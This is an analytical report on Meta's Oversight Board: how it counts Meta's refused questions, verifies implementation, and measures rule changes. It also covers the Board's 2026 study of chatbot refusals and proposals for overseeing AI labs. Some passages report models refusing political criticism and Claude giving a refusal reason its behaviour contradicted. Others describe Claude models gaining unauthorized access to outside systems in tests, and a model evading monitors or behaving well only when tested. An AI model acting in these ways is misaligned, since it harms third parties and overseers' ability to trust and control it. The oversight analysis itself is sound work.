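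Some refusals don't seem to appear in the totals. In the drill music case, the Board asked Meta to refer the original post for review, and Meta declined. The Board mentioned the refusal in a footnote about delays but didn't include it among the three unanswered questions listed for the case. Perhaps the Board didn't regard this as a request for information.

The counts also leave out questions that the Board never asked, and the Board's own choices affect the refusal rate. It can lower the rate by adding easy questions, splitting one question into three, or no longer asking for things that Meta always refuses. Meta declined four questions about past violations in the Board's first six decisions, and the later reports describe no unanswered questions of this kind. The Board's report for the third quarter of 2022 welcomed "more extensive enforcement histories", which suggests that Meta had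 started to provide this information. But the totals would look the same if the Board's staff had stopped asking for it.

### Whether publication changed Meta's behavior

The Board believed Meta had improved. In its report for the first quarter of 2022, the Board said Meta had left only one of 116 questions unanswered in decisions since October 2021, compared with 18 (19 in the Board's own tables) in the first nine months of that year. The share of questions left unanswered fell from 7.3% to 0.9%.

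The share of questions Meta left unanswered fell from 11.6% to 8.0% to 4.9% over the first three quarters of 2021, and all of those decisions came out before the first totals were published in October. There were no refusals in the fourth quarter, which fits the idea that publicity worked. But the Oversight Board's *Q4 2021 transparency report* shows that the quarter's three cases had gone to panels on September 1, so Meta may have answered many of the questions before it saw any totals. Meta already knew by then that a refusal could become public, because the Trump decision had listed seven of them in May.

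The improvement also didn't fully last. In the fourth quarter of 2022, Meta left 5.0% of the questions about cases unanswered, almost exactly the same rate as in the third quarter of 2021.

Comparing whole years helps a little. In cases alone, the share of questions Meta answered in full rose from 86% in 2021 to 89% in 2022, and the unanswered share fell from 6.1% to 2.7%. Including the two advisory opinions lowers the 2022 share of full answers to 86%, the same as in 2021, when there were no advisory opinions.

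Much of that fall comes from the Trump case. Without it, the unanswered share was 4.5% in 2021 (12 of 267) and 2.7% in 2022 (7 of 256). At that 2021 rate, Meta would have left 11 or 12 questions unanswered in 2022 instead of seven, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

Even if the improvement was real, several things other than the totals could have caused it. The cross-check disclosures embarrassed Meta in September 2021, and it promised the Board more context the following month. The two sides had agreed on deadlines. The Board's staff, who asked the questions, and Meta's employees, who answered them, had also had a year of practice.

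The Board's descriptions of what it received are better evidence of a change than its totals. In early 2022 it noted that Meta's case briefings now gave more detail on how moderators and staff had handled a post. A few months later it praised Meta for explaining why some data would take long to produce and for being open to other ways of providing it. It still complained that when Meta admitted a mistake, the company defended its corrected decision instead of explaining the original one.

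The Board said this improvement followed Meta's promise of October 2021, so the leak that led to the promise probably contributed more than the published totals did. Publishing the totals may have helped keep Meta to its word, but the data can't show that it did.

### When the totals stopped

The last clear total covers the first quarter of 2023, when Meta answered 53 of 56 questions in full and three in part. In its *Q1 2023 Transparency Report* (2023), the Oversight Board called this the highest share of questions answered since it began keeping count, and promised to keep publishing transparency reports every quarter.

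The Board did issue one for the following quarter. But when it announced its *H2 2023 Transparency Report* (2024), it gave no count of questions and said the reports would now appear twice a year. Its annual report for 2024 has no totals either.

The exact end of the series is uncertain, because the Board's short announcements sometimes omit figures that are in the full reports. The Oversight Board (2021), for example, left the count out of its announcement for the third quarter of 2021 but included it in the full report. The full reports for the rest of 2023 may contain a few more totals. In the Board's annual reports, the subject became less prominent sooner. The 2021 edition spent about three pages on the Board's questions, but the contents page of the 2022 edition lists no section on them.

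The Board doesn't appear to have given a reason. It may have thought the numbers were no longer interesting once Meta was answering 95% of its questions. Its reports were also focusing more on the effects of its recommendations, which make a better case for the Board's usefulness than a table of questions does. It was cutting its budget in 2024, too. These explanations are guesses, and none of them implies that Meta asked for the change.

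Individual decisions can still describe the exchange, but the 2026 passport decision, for example, doesn't separate full answers from partial ones. A researcher would struggle to continue the old series from wording like that.

The gap covers the Board's busiest period, including 2024, when it issued 34 standard and expedited decisions. If it asked as many questions per decision as in 2022, it sent Meta around 700 questions that year, nearly as many as in the whole published series. Later totals would also have offered a rough test of whether publishing the number of refusals kept it down. The secretariat probably still has most of the information needed to update the table.

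## Checking Meta's answers without relying on Meta

The Board's staff also look for their own evidence to check what Meta tells them. They require proof that Meta has carried out recommendations, and they count public posts before and after a rule change. Since 2026, they have also tested AI models directly. Meta still controls most of the evidence for the first two methods.

### Proof that Meta carried out a recommendation

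In the Board's first year, the staff recorded whether Meta agreed to a recommendation but had no way to check what Meta did next. Some of Meta's replies didn't address the request. In January 2021, for example, the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced all its rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Meta promised instead to look for ways to describe its work against COVID-19 misinformation. Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, writing from inside the Board's data team, describe this exchange in *Burden of Proof*. They blame the confusion partly on the Board, which had put several requests into one recommendation and hadn't said what would count as success.

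The Board set up an Implementation Committee of its members in July 2021 and hired the data team to support it. The Board now asks for one change per recommendation and usually names the evidence that would prove Meta had made it. In the Iranian slogan case, for example, the Board wanted to know how many posts Meta had restored and how many accounts were affected. If Meta says it has made a change but publishes nothing to confirm it, the Board puts the recommendation in a separate category.

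The Oversight Board's 2024 annual report shows how much difference this makes:

| Status on August 18, 2025 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented, with published proof | 60 | 19.0% |
| Partly implemented, with published proof | 47 | 14.9% |
| Progress reported | 89 | 28.3% |
| Meta reports it as done or as existing work, without published proof | 47 | 14.9% |
| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 3.8% |
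| Declined | 34 | 10.8% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8.3% |
| Total of the rows | 315 | 100% |

Published evidence confirms full or partial implementation of 107 recommendations, or 34%. The report's headline figure is 74% because it also counts work in progress and work that Meta reports without published evidence. The four favorable rows actually add up to 243, or 77%, which doesn't quite match the headline. The report lists 317 recommendations in total, and the two missing from the rows may have been waiting for Meta's first response. The Board has more recently put Meta's implementation rate at 75%, which is probably a similar mixture.

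The verified share is rising. In December 2023 it was 27% of 242 recommendations. It understates what Meta has done, because outsiders can read changes to Meta's public rules but can't see changes to its moderation software. Shiffman and colleagues reported that about half of the verified recommendations concerned the wording of rules, while changes to enforcement made up nearly half of the recommendations still in progress.

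Meta's own count is more generous. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, Meta said it had committed to implementing, or was exploring whether it could implement, 80% of 326 recommendations. The 80% can therefore include recommendations Meta has not decided to adopt. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* also defines "complete" to include partial implementation in line with Meta's own response. The Board instead measures Meta's work against what the Board asked for.

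Two recommendations about research tools show the gap. Outside researchers, including the Board's, used to follow public posts with CrowdTangle, a tool that Meta owned and later replaced with the Meta Content Library. The Board asked Meta to give former CrowdTangle users access to the Library within three weeks of applying. As proof, it wanted a list of those users and evidence that at least 75% had received access on time. It also asked Meta to make the Library at least as good as CrowdTangle, and to show this with a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said they could continue their work.

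In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta marked both recommendations complete. For the first, it refused to share the list, citing privacy, and described a new application portal instead. For the second, it pointed to a log of product updates and its conversations with users, but gave no survey results. Meta didn't supply the evidence the Board had specified, though the Library may well have improved.

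When Meta does supply figures, they can be hard to interpret. After the Board found that software had wrongly removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms, Meta improved its detection. It reported that over 30 days in 2023 the improvements had sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically, and that a second new system had done the same for another 1,000. But Meta didn't say how many breast cancer posts it was still removing, so the Board couldn't tell whether Meta had fixed most of the problem or a small part. Meta also couldn't total the posts saved from automatic removal since 2021, because it hadn't kept the data.

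In another case, Meta had mistaken Indigenous art for hate speech, and the Board asked how accurately moderators recognized art and speech condemning human rights abuses. Meta had no ready sample of such posts, and its experts would have had to label one by hand. Thirteen months later, it provided an accuracy figure for its hate speech enforcement as a whole. That figure did not address the Board's concern that a rule could work well on average and still fail a small community.

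If the Board had just asked Meta whether it followed each recommendation, Meta would have said yes for 47 that the Board can't confirm. Requiring proof lets the Board separate those from the rest. But the Board still needs Meta to explain why it rejected an idea, what instructions moderators receive and which changes it considered.

### Counting posts before and after a rule change

The data team can sometimes find evidence that Meta hasn't provided. Meta said it had followed the Board's advice on the Iranian slogan but gave no figures on restored posts. Memetica, the research firm that had worked on the case, had saved a set of public posts containing the slogan in October 2022. The data team later searched the same dates with CrowdTangle and found 38 posts missing from Memetica's set, 18 on Instagram and 20 on Facebook. The team assumed that Meta had restored them.

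The increase was statistically significant on Instagram but not on Facebook. Shiffman and colleagues interpreted the result cautiously because they couldn't confirm that Meta had restored any particular post. Fourteen posts had also disappeared since the first search, and the team couldn't tell whether Meta or the users had deleted them.

The team's next published study was larger and concerned "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta removed the word whenever someone used it for a person on its list of dangerous individuals, and it led to more removals than any other word. But people also use it for someone who has died honorably or unexpectedly. Meta asked the Board for advice in February 2023. The Board had prepared its opinion before the Hamas attacks of October 7, then held it back to see whether the war would change Meta's policy, according to Axios' *Meta's broad-brush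 ban on Islamic term harmed free speech, board rules* (2024). In March 2024 the Board advised Meta to end the blanket ban, and Meta agreed that July. Users may now apply the word to a listed person if the post neither signals violence nor praises the person.

The data team measured the effect using the Meta Content Library, to which Meta had given the Board access in 2024. It collected 31,498 posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The daily number of these posts was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025, after the change, than from March to August 2024, before it. If both periods covered whole months, the number rose from about 72 posts a day to about 86.

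One would expect that result if the new rule worked, but the comparison can't show that the rule caused it. People use "shaheed" more when someone has died in a conflict. The second period began a few days after Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, and included the death of Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas. But the first period included the war in Gaza and the killing of another Hamas leader, Ismail Haniyeh, so the news could have biased the result in either direction. Meta also loosened its enforcement generally in January 2025, halfway through the second period.

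A control group would have helped. The team could have tracked another Arabic word that people use when reporting deaths but that Meta had never restricted. If posts with that word also rose by about 20%, the new rule probably explains little of the increase.

The count also includes posts that the old rule never banned, such as those calling a dead relative a martyr. Reading a random sample of a few hundred posts from each period would show how many referred to people on Meta's list. It would also show whether praise for terrorists had increased, which was the risk Meta was trying to avoid. The 50,000-view threshold is a separate problem because it excludes nearly everything ordinary users write.

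Timing could have made the effect look smaller than it was. Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* (2024) reported Meta's decision in July, within the "before" period. Anyone who started using the word more freely after hearing the news would have raised the baseline.

Both organizations also had an interest in a positive result. The Board was measuring the success of its own advice, and Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) repeats the 19.5% as the impact of Meta's reform. The figure may still be right, but an outside academic would have been a better judge of it.

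The team depended on Meta throughout. Meta decides who can use the Library and what it contains, and it has added new types of content over time. If it added any between the two periods, the count could have risen even if people posted no more than before. The Library covers only public material that is still on the platforms, so researchers can't use it to count what Meta has removed. Meta could also close it, as it closed CrowdTangle. Most published assessments of the Board's impact don't use the Library. Meta produces them mainly from its own internal data, according to its *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact*.

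Even so, the Board learned something it might not have learned by asking Meta. Meta can truthfully say that it has changed a rule while moderators are still applying the old one, and the Board would have had reason to suspect this if the number of posts had stayed flat. The most direct measure would have been the number of "shaheed" posts Meta was removing before and after the change, but only Meta could provide that.

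### Testing AI models directly

In July 2026 the Board published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, its first research on a subject other than social media moderation. The Board's staff wanted to know whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, are less willing to criticize governments that punish criticism, even when the person asking lives somewhere else.

They tested ten models, two each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, and one each from Meta and xAI. They chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In each place they picked four targets: a high office, a named person, an institution and the government in general.

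The staff put seven requests to every model about every target:

- two for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick;
- three for a yes-or-no opinion, on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it and whether there were good reasons to protest against it;
- two involving violence, one for an argument justifying it and one for a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

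They sent each request five times, 14,000 in all, and received 13,524 answers. The rest failed for technical reasons. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address in March 2026. The staff reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's commercial cloud services and switched off the extra safety filters there, so the results don't necessarily match what people see in a chatbot app.

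Software sorted the answers into those that refused and those that complied. A flyer that praised its target counted as a refusal, as did an opinion that never reached a yes or no. Human reviewers then labeled 390 answers without seeing the software's labels, and their labels matched the software's 97% of the time.

The models refused 14% of requests for criticism of the permissive governments and 34% for the restrictive ones. The averages hide large differences between models:

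| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance. After the staff adjusted for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive governments. But the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, probably because the comparison covers only ten places.

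The restrictive laws made no significant difference to how often models refused the other requests. In both groups, models declined 41% of requests for opinions and more than 90% of those involving violence.

But the opinions differed. Models were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government, and also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive one. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% in permissive places. A model can warn that a protest in Saudi Arabia is dangerous without siding with the Saudi government, so the second finding is less worrying than it sounds. A few models also dominated these results because they were the most willing to give an opinion. DeepSeek-V3 gave favorable opinions of China's leaders and institutions in all 60 of its answers.

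### What the tests can and can't explain

The clearest advantage of testing was that the staff could compare a model's stated reasons with its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, and said it could not make one about any "specific political leader." It then produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Someone who asked only about the crown prince would probably have believed that the model refused such requests for every political leader. The Board had no such comparison to test Facebook's description of cross-check.

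Testing couldn't reveal why the models behaved this way. The Oversight Board lists several possible causes, including patterns in the training data, later training that makes models cautious, and deliberate restrictions by the companies. The results for Taiwan are a reason to doubt that the models simply reflect local law. Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet the ten models refused about 24% of requests to criticize its authorities, compared with 11% for the other four permissive places. They refused less often for one of the five restrictive countries. Perhaps the models had learned to avoid subjects that are sensitive in China, or political disputes more generally.

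The published results also contain a mistake. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for critical material, but a table on Taiwan lists its refusal rate for those requests as 25%. The table's Google and DeepSeek rows are probably mislabeled, since rearranging the labels reproduces the text's figures for all four models. The mistake doesn't affect the averages, but it would mislead anyone using the table to compare companies.

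A company could settle some of this by saying whether any government had asked it to restrict criticism, whether it had trained the model to avoid certain leaders, and whether its own tests had found the same pattern. The Board urged AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. But of the six companies, only Meta has agreed to answer the Board's questions, and that agreement concerns decisions about content on its platforms.

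*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reported that the Associated Press had emailed several of the companies the Board tested about the study and received no immediate replies. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* pointed out that the Board has no formal way to influence those companies.

Meta had no role in the research, and the Board treated Llama like the other models. Llama had one of the widest gaps between the two groups of countries, an unflattering result for Meta, the Board's funder. The Board also paid Duco Advisors for an independent review, though Duco wasn't a complete outsider because it has supplied research for the Board's cases.

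Other researchers can repeat the tests without anyone's permission, at least for the DeepSeek and Meta models, whose developers have released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They should also test in more than one language, because the Board's English-only tests could not detect differences between languages. Tang described a separate study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which American academics asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English it answered that China is not generally considered one, while in Chinese it answered that this depended on the definition.

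The Board's next AI project will rely on Meta much more. In March 2026 Meta said it planned to use advanced AI models to enforce its content rules. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on October 1, announced research to guide any company that does this. The Board wanted to know how such models compare with human reviewers and older software, how well they handle languages with little training data, and when they should pass a post to a person. It had no results yet and was inviting public comments, including on how to audit these systems.

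The Board said it would draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. That access should let the Board examine software that outsiders can't reach, and perhaps see mistakes before they affect billions of users. But Meta grants the access, and confidentiality could prevent the Board from publishing the evidence behind its conclusions.

The Board does have its own record of well over a hundred decided cases, each with a reasoned ruling on whether a post should stay up. The staff could run those posts through Meta's system and count how often the system reached the same result as the Board. The published decisions may be in the model's training data, so the staff would need to include cases that the Board had decided but not yet announced.

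## Proposals to give AI labs a similar overseer

Since late 2025, members of Meta's Oversight Board have argued that AI companies need a similar overseer. Their proposals cover in some detail who should sit on such a body and how it should publish its decisions, but contain very little about its staff or what a lab would have to tell it. State laws are more specific about what labs must disclose, and a draft bill in Congress would put government evaluators inside the labs.

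### What Board members have proposed

Board members published at least six articles on AI oversight between December 2025 and September 2026, and the Board published an open letter in October. The authors have an interest in the outcome. Engadget pointed out that members naturally want to expand their purview. A contract with an AI company would also give the Board a second source of income, and Meta has promised funding only through 2028. Suzanne Nossel, a Board member who wrote several of the articles, told Engadget that she was not directly pitching the Board to Anthropic. The arguments may still be right, but the Board already has most of the features they recommend.

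Early in 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution", 80 pages on the values and conduct it wants from its AI model, Claude. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel objected that the document instructs the model but gives users no rights. If Claude wrongly refuses a request, the user cannot appeal, and nobody outside Anthropic reviews the refusal. Nossel wanted users to have clear rules, explanations of decisions that materially affect them, and a way to contest harmful answers, unexplained refusals and patterns of error. She also proposed an independent body that would publish its decisions with reasons. These were her own views, not those of the whole Board.

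Nossel suggested that Claude should explain why it declined to answer and whether it chose the least restrictive option. The Oversight Board's tests in July showed a weakness in this idea, because Claude's stated reason for one set of refusals didn't match its behavior. An overseer would have needed Anthropic's training and testing records to find out why, and her article doesn't cover how the overseer would get them.

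The most complete design comes from two other members, a constitutional lawyer and a Brazilian technology lawyer. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) urges labs to set up bodies that decide specific questions about whether a company is living up to its stated values. Some decisions would bind the company and others would be advice, but the company would have to respond publicly to both. The body would control its own membership, and members would serve fixed, staggered terms. It would judge the company by standards the company couldn't change for its own convenience, such as human rights law or a charter it had committed to in advance.

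*What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) lists what companies need in order to consult outside experts credibly. One of the Board's founding members made a broader case in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, published in Just Security.

| Article | Funding | Members | Standards | Staff | Access to information |
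|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carozza and Nossel | "Substantial financial investment" | Broadly representative | Human rights law | Not mentioned | "Transparent data sharing" |
| Nossel | Not mentioned | Diverse experts | Human rights law and a bill of rights for users | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Just Security | Several sources, such as an industry-wide fund | Chosen by the body itself, including engineers | Not specified | "Resources" to anticipate risks | Not mentioned |
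| Yoshino and Lemos | Irrevocable | From many regions, removable only for cause | Beyond the company's day-to-day control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All of them except Carozza and Nossel also call for published decisions.

Yoshino and Lemos want to stop a company from taking back its money to punish a decision. Meta's trust already prevents that, yet the Board still had to negotiate over its future in 2026. Their minimum requirements don't specify how long a funding commitment should last or call for a second funder. The founding member's proposed industry-wide fund would do more to solve the problem. It would work like the funds that helped extend internet access, with companies paying because their products burden society.

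The gap on information matters more, partly because the Board may have had most of its effect through recommendations, where it relies most on what Meta tells it. The following month, Yoshino was a guest on *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), a podcast by two law professors. He said he had cared most about binding rulings before he joined the Board. He now thinks the recommendations have had the greater effect, because many of the binding cases corrected obvious mistakes while the recommendations addressed why such mistakes happen. If he is right, an AI overseer would depend on information even more than on binding powers.

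He came closest to the subject when he said that the Board has only "a keyhole" into Meta's operations, though that is more than anyone else outside the company has. *Working in Partnership*, the Oversight Board's guidance for other companies, describes oversight as companies "opening their internal processes" and inviting outsiders to review their decisions. The word "inviting" fairly describes Meta's bylaws, which let Meta decide for itself when to refuse a question.

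The Oversight Board collectively addressed an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), to the people building AI. In a one-line summary, Sina Finance (2026) reported that the letter called for any oversight body to have a diverse membership, avoid working in isolation and be independent of the companies it oversees. Two weeks earlier, in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) had also drawn on her time on the Board to assess what effective AI oversight would require.

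### The Board's talks with AI companies

Carozza told Engadget in December 2025 that the Board had also held "really preliminary" discussions with AI companies, which he didn't name. By April 2026, some had privately signaled that they were open to working with it, according to an unnamed source familiar with the Board, though none had said so publicly.

Any such work requires Meta to agree to change the Board's governing documents. The two sides began discussing this in the fall of 2025, and Meta had not answered by the following April. Engadget thought top executives would probably have to approve the change.

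Confidentiality is one obstacle. Meta's officials have spent years briefing members on how its moderation systems work and on other nonpublic matters. Members have promised to keep this information secret, but a member who knows where Meta's detection software fails can't forget it while advising a competitor on its safety filters. Law firms handle similar conflicts by keeping teams apart, and the Board could assign different members and case managers to each company. It would have to change its procedures, because all 20 members can currently read and comment on every draft decision.

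Commercial rivalry is the other obstacle. Meta's executives once promoted the idea that the Board might serve other social media platforms. The companies now interested are building the same kind of AI models as Meta, so Meta would be sharing the Board with its competitors.

Those competitors have reasons to hesitate too. Yoshino told Frazier and colleagues that when the Board approached other companies, it had "one door slammed in our face after another". He thought they doubted that Meta's overseer could keep their secrets and didn't want Meta to get the credit if they joined. Some had told him directly that they read the Board's opinions for free and saw no reason to sign up. People at TikTok and YouTube told Klonick that their companies hadn't joined because their reputations weren't suffering as badly as Meta's.

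The free-rider problem is probably smaller for AI. A published ruling on satire can help any platform that hosts satire, but a lab can't learn anything about its own safety tests from a finding that another lab skipped one, so it would have to be reviewed itself to get the benefit.

Yoshino concluded that a body created by one company is unlikely to attract other companies, so each lab might need its own. He would have preferred several companies, rather than Meta alone, to share the Board's cost from the beginning.

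### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic already has a body meant to hold it to its mission, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust appoints directors to the company's board, and its appointees are now a majority. In a 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Trust as an example of accountability. Yoshino and Lemos called it "genuinely innovative" but complained that outsiders can see almost nothing of how it operates.

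An overseer needs staff, money and information to do its work. The Oversight Board has published its headcount, most of Meta's contributions to its budget and the rules on what Meta must tell it. The Trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders can't consult it to find out whether the trustees have staff, how much they can spend or what Anthropic has to disclose to them. Yoshino said in the podcast that he found this secrecy "really alarming".

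The Trust could still be better informed than the Oversight Board. It appoints directors of Anthropic, and company directors normally have a legal right to inspect the company's records, which no member of the Oversight Board has at Meta. But directors don't normally publish what they find, and the trustees may have less access than the directors they appoint. Anthropic could answer most of these questions by publishing the agreement.

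### The case against a voluntary overseer

A company that creates its own overseer can usually get rid of it. Carozza and Nossel cite Twitter, where Elon Musk announced a new council on content moderation after buying the company and dissolved the existing one two months later. Meta has kept its Board but left it out of its January 2025 rule changes. A coalition of more than 250 members then urged the Board to resign in protest, arguing that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight", according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*.

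AI labs are under more competitive pressure than Meta was when it set up the Board. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safety measures. Just Security reported that this pledge virtually disappeared from the February 2026 version, and that Anthropic's chief scientist said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The founding member took this as proof that labs need outside oversight. It also gives reason to doubt that voluntary oversight would last, since a lab could abandon an inconvenient overseer for the same reason Anthropic abandoned its pledge. A long contract paid in advance would make that harder, but a lab would have to agree to one.

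Formal power doesn't guarantee that an overseer can enforce its decisions, either. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. In the podcast, Klonick recalled that it did so in 2023, but the employees revolted, Altman returned and most of the directors left.

Critiques such as *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* also dispute whether a body without legal backing has any right to the authority it claims. The podcast's hosts raised a related worry, that private oversight could make corporate power look more legitimate than it is. Yoshino replied that he had seen no evidence of the Board protecting Meta from regulation or slowing the European Union's Digital Services Act. That is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can observe which laws other legislators would have passed without the Board.

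Klonick is more favorable to the Board than many academics are. She said that skeptical groups had come to value it by its fifth anniversary, and that senior people at Meta who had once tried to kill it had changed their minds. She said one reason was that the Board does difficult thinking for Meta's policy team. Support inside the company should help the Board survive. But managers can value an overseer because it is useful to them, so their approval is weak evidence that it restrains them.

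Another objection is that an overseer may lack the competence to judge AI labs' decisions. Frazier argued that recognizing a hateful post is easy compared with deciding whether a lab should release an agent that could replace thousands of workers, and that few people have the knowledge and time to judge such things. Bhattacharya reported that Rachel Adams similarly questioned whether the Board could identify systemic harms at scale and set precedents that change products. Most of the Board's members come from law. People with that background can judge whether a lab broke a promise, but they would need technical staff to judge whether it had tested a model properly. Apart from the founding member's call for engineers among the members, the articles contain few suggestions for addressing this.

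The main reply to the critics is that legislation is too slow. Yoshino and Lemos accept that it is necessary, but argue that by the time lawmakers have dealt with one generation of technology, companies have moved on to the next. An existing overseer could indeed start asking about a new model the week it came out, without waiting for anyone to amend a statute.

Creating an overseer can take a long time. Meta's Oversight Board issued its first decisions more than two years after Zuckerberg announced it. Yoshino himself predicted that AI companies would not set up similar bodies until a crisis larger than the alleged chatbot-related suicides forced them to. Legislators can also be slow to act before a crisis, but three American states have already passed laws on frontier AI.

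### What the law requires or would require

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) covers three federal proposals, none of which has become law. Of these, the SAFE AI Act goes furthest toward giving outsiders access.

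| Measure | Status | What it requires or would require |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
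| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to the other states'; annual independent audits from 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The reporting rules in California and New York are stronger than Meta's promises to the Board in that they set deadlines, and New York can fine a company that breaks its law. Meta's bylaws set no deadline for answering the Board's questions and no penalty for failing to answer. But the reports the states require cover subjects that legislators chose in advance. The Board's broad question in the Trump case brought cross-check to light, which a duty to report incidents might not have done.

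California's whistleblower protections may be at least as important, because they make it safer for employees to reveal what a company has left out, as Frances Haugen did with cross-check.

The Illinois audits are closer to the Board's work, because an auditor has to ask for evidence and judge it. The auditors' independence will depend largely on who chooses and pays them. If labs hire their own, as companies generally do for financial audits, an auditor who wants next year's contract will depend on the lab much as the Board depends on Meta when its funding comes up for renewal.

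The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organizations that test AI systems, has tried to address this problem for voluntary reviews. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) welcomed statements by the heads of several AI companies in favor of having outside evaluators work inside their companies. It asked that labs not own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings. The evaluators would examine training, deployment and safeguards as well as the models, and would disclose what access they had received. If Meta's Board evaluated Meta's models, it might not meet the conditions on independence, since Meta selects the Board's trustees and pays for the Board's other work.

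That letter is far more specific about access than the Board members' articles, but it too depends on labs agreeing. It was also one of several competing appeals. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared it with three others and found that few people had signed more than one. All four called for independent oversight, but they were organized separately and had different priorities. Pielemeier's organization helped lead one of them.

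Congress could make outside review compulsory, and its members have considered several ways to do so. An August article in Fortune (2026) argued for the FRONTIER Act, under which experts outside the labs would evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. According to the article, the law would create a new profession of engineers and auditors, since most people with the necessary expertise now work for the labs. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer. A Lawfare podcast discussed the possibility that the White House might set up an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, which is funded by American brokerage firms and polices them under government supervision.

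Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators working inside a lab could see things that written questions would miss, and the lab couldn't threaten their budget. How much they learned would depend on which files and systems they could open under the final text. The draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, which supports Yoshino and Lemos's point about delay.

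Government evaluators would also depend on the government. Just Security's founding member wants an overseer independent of both the state and the company, and cites the Defense Department's 2026 decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after Amodei resisted some military uses of its models. Some commentators saw the label as political retaliation. An administration could misuse evaluators' access to a lab's files to punish the lab, or tell evaluators not to investigate thoroughly if it wanted to help the lab.

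## Staff and questions for an overseer of an AI lab

Only Meta can explain why its software missed the fake video of the Scottish councillor, but the disputed video is short, and a Board member who has to rule on it can watch it on any phone.

Suppose an AI lab tells its overseer that its newest model won't try to evade the software that monitors it. The model is a huge file of numbers, and reading them won't reveal what it will do. Someone has to put the model in many situations where evasion would help it finish a task, record what happens, and work out whether it behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested. This requires the lab's test results, access to the model, computing power, and people who can run experiments and assess other people's experiments critically.

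### Skills the staff would need

The Board's July 2026 study of chatbots shows how much outsiders can learn without a lab's help, but it covered only models that anyone can pay to use. Labs often use their newest models internally before selling access to them. Released models also have safeguards that can hide what the models can do. In cybersecurity tests, models normally run without these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

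Anthropic investigated tests in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a session) and found three incidents. After a fourth came to light, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of those, and Claude reviewed them. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would need about 85 working years to get through them all.

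An overseer would have to use AI for this kind of reading too, and would need a way to check the AI's work. It could, for example, hide some known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the software finds. The staff would need to include:

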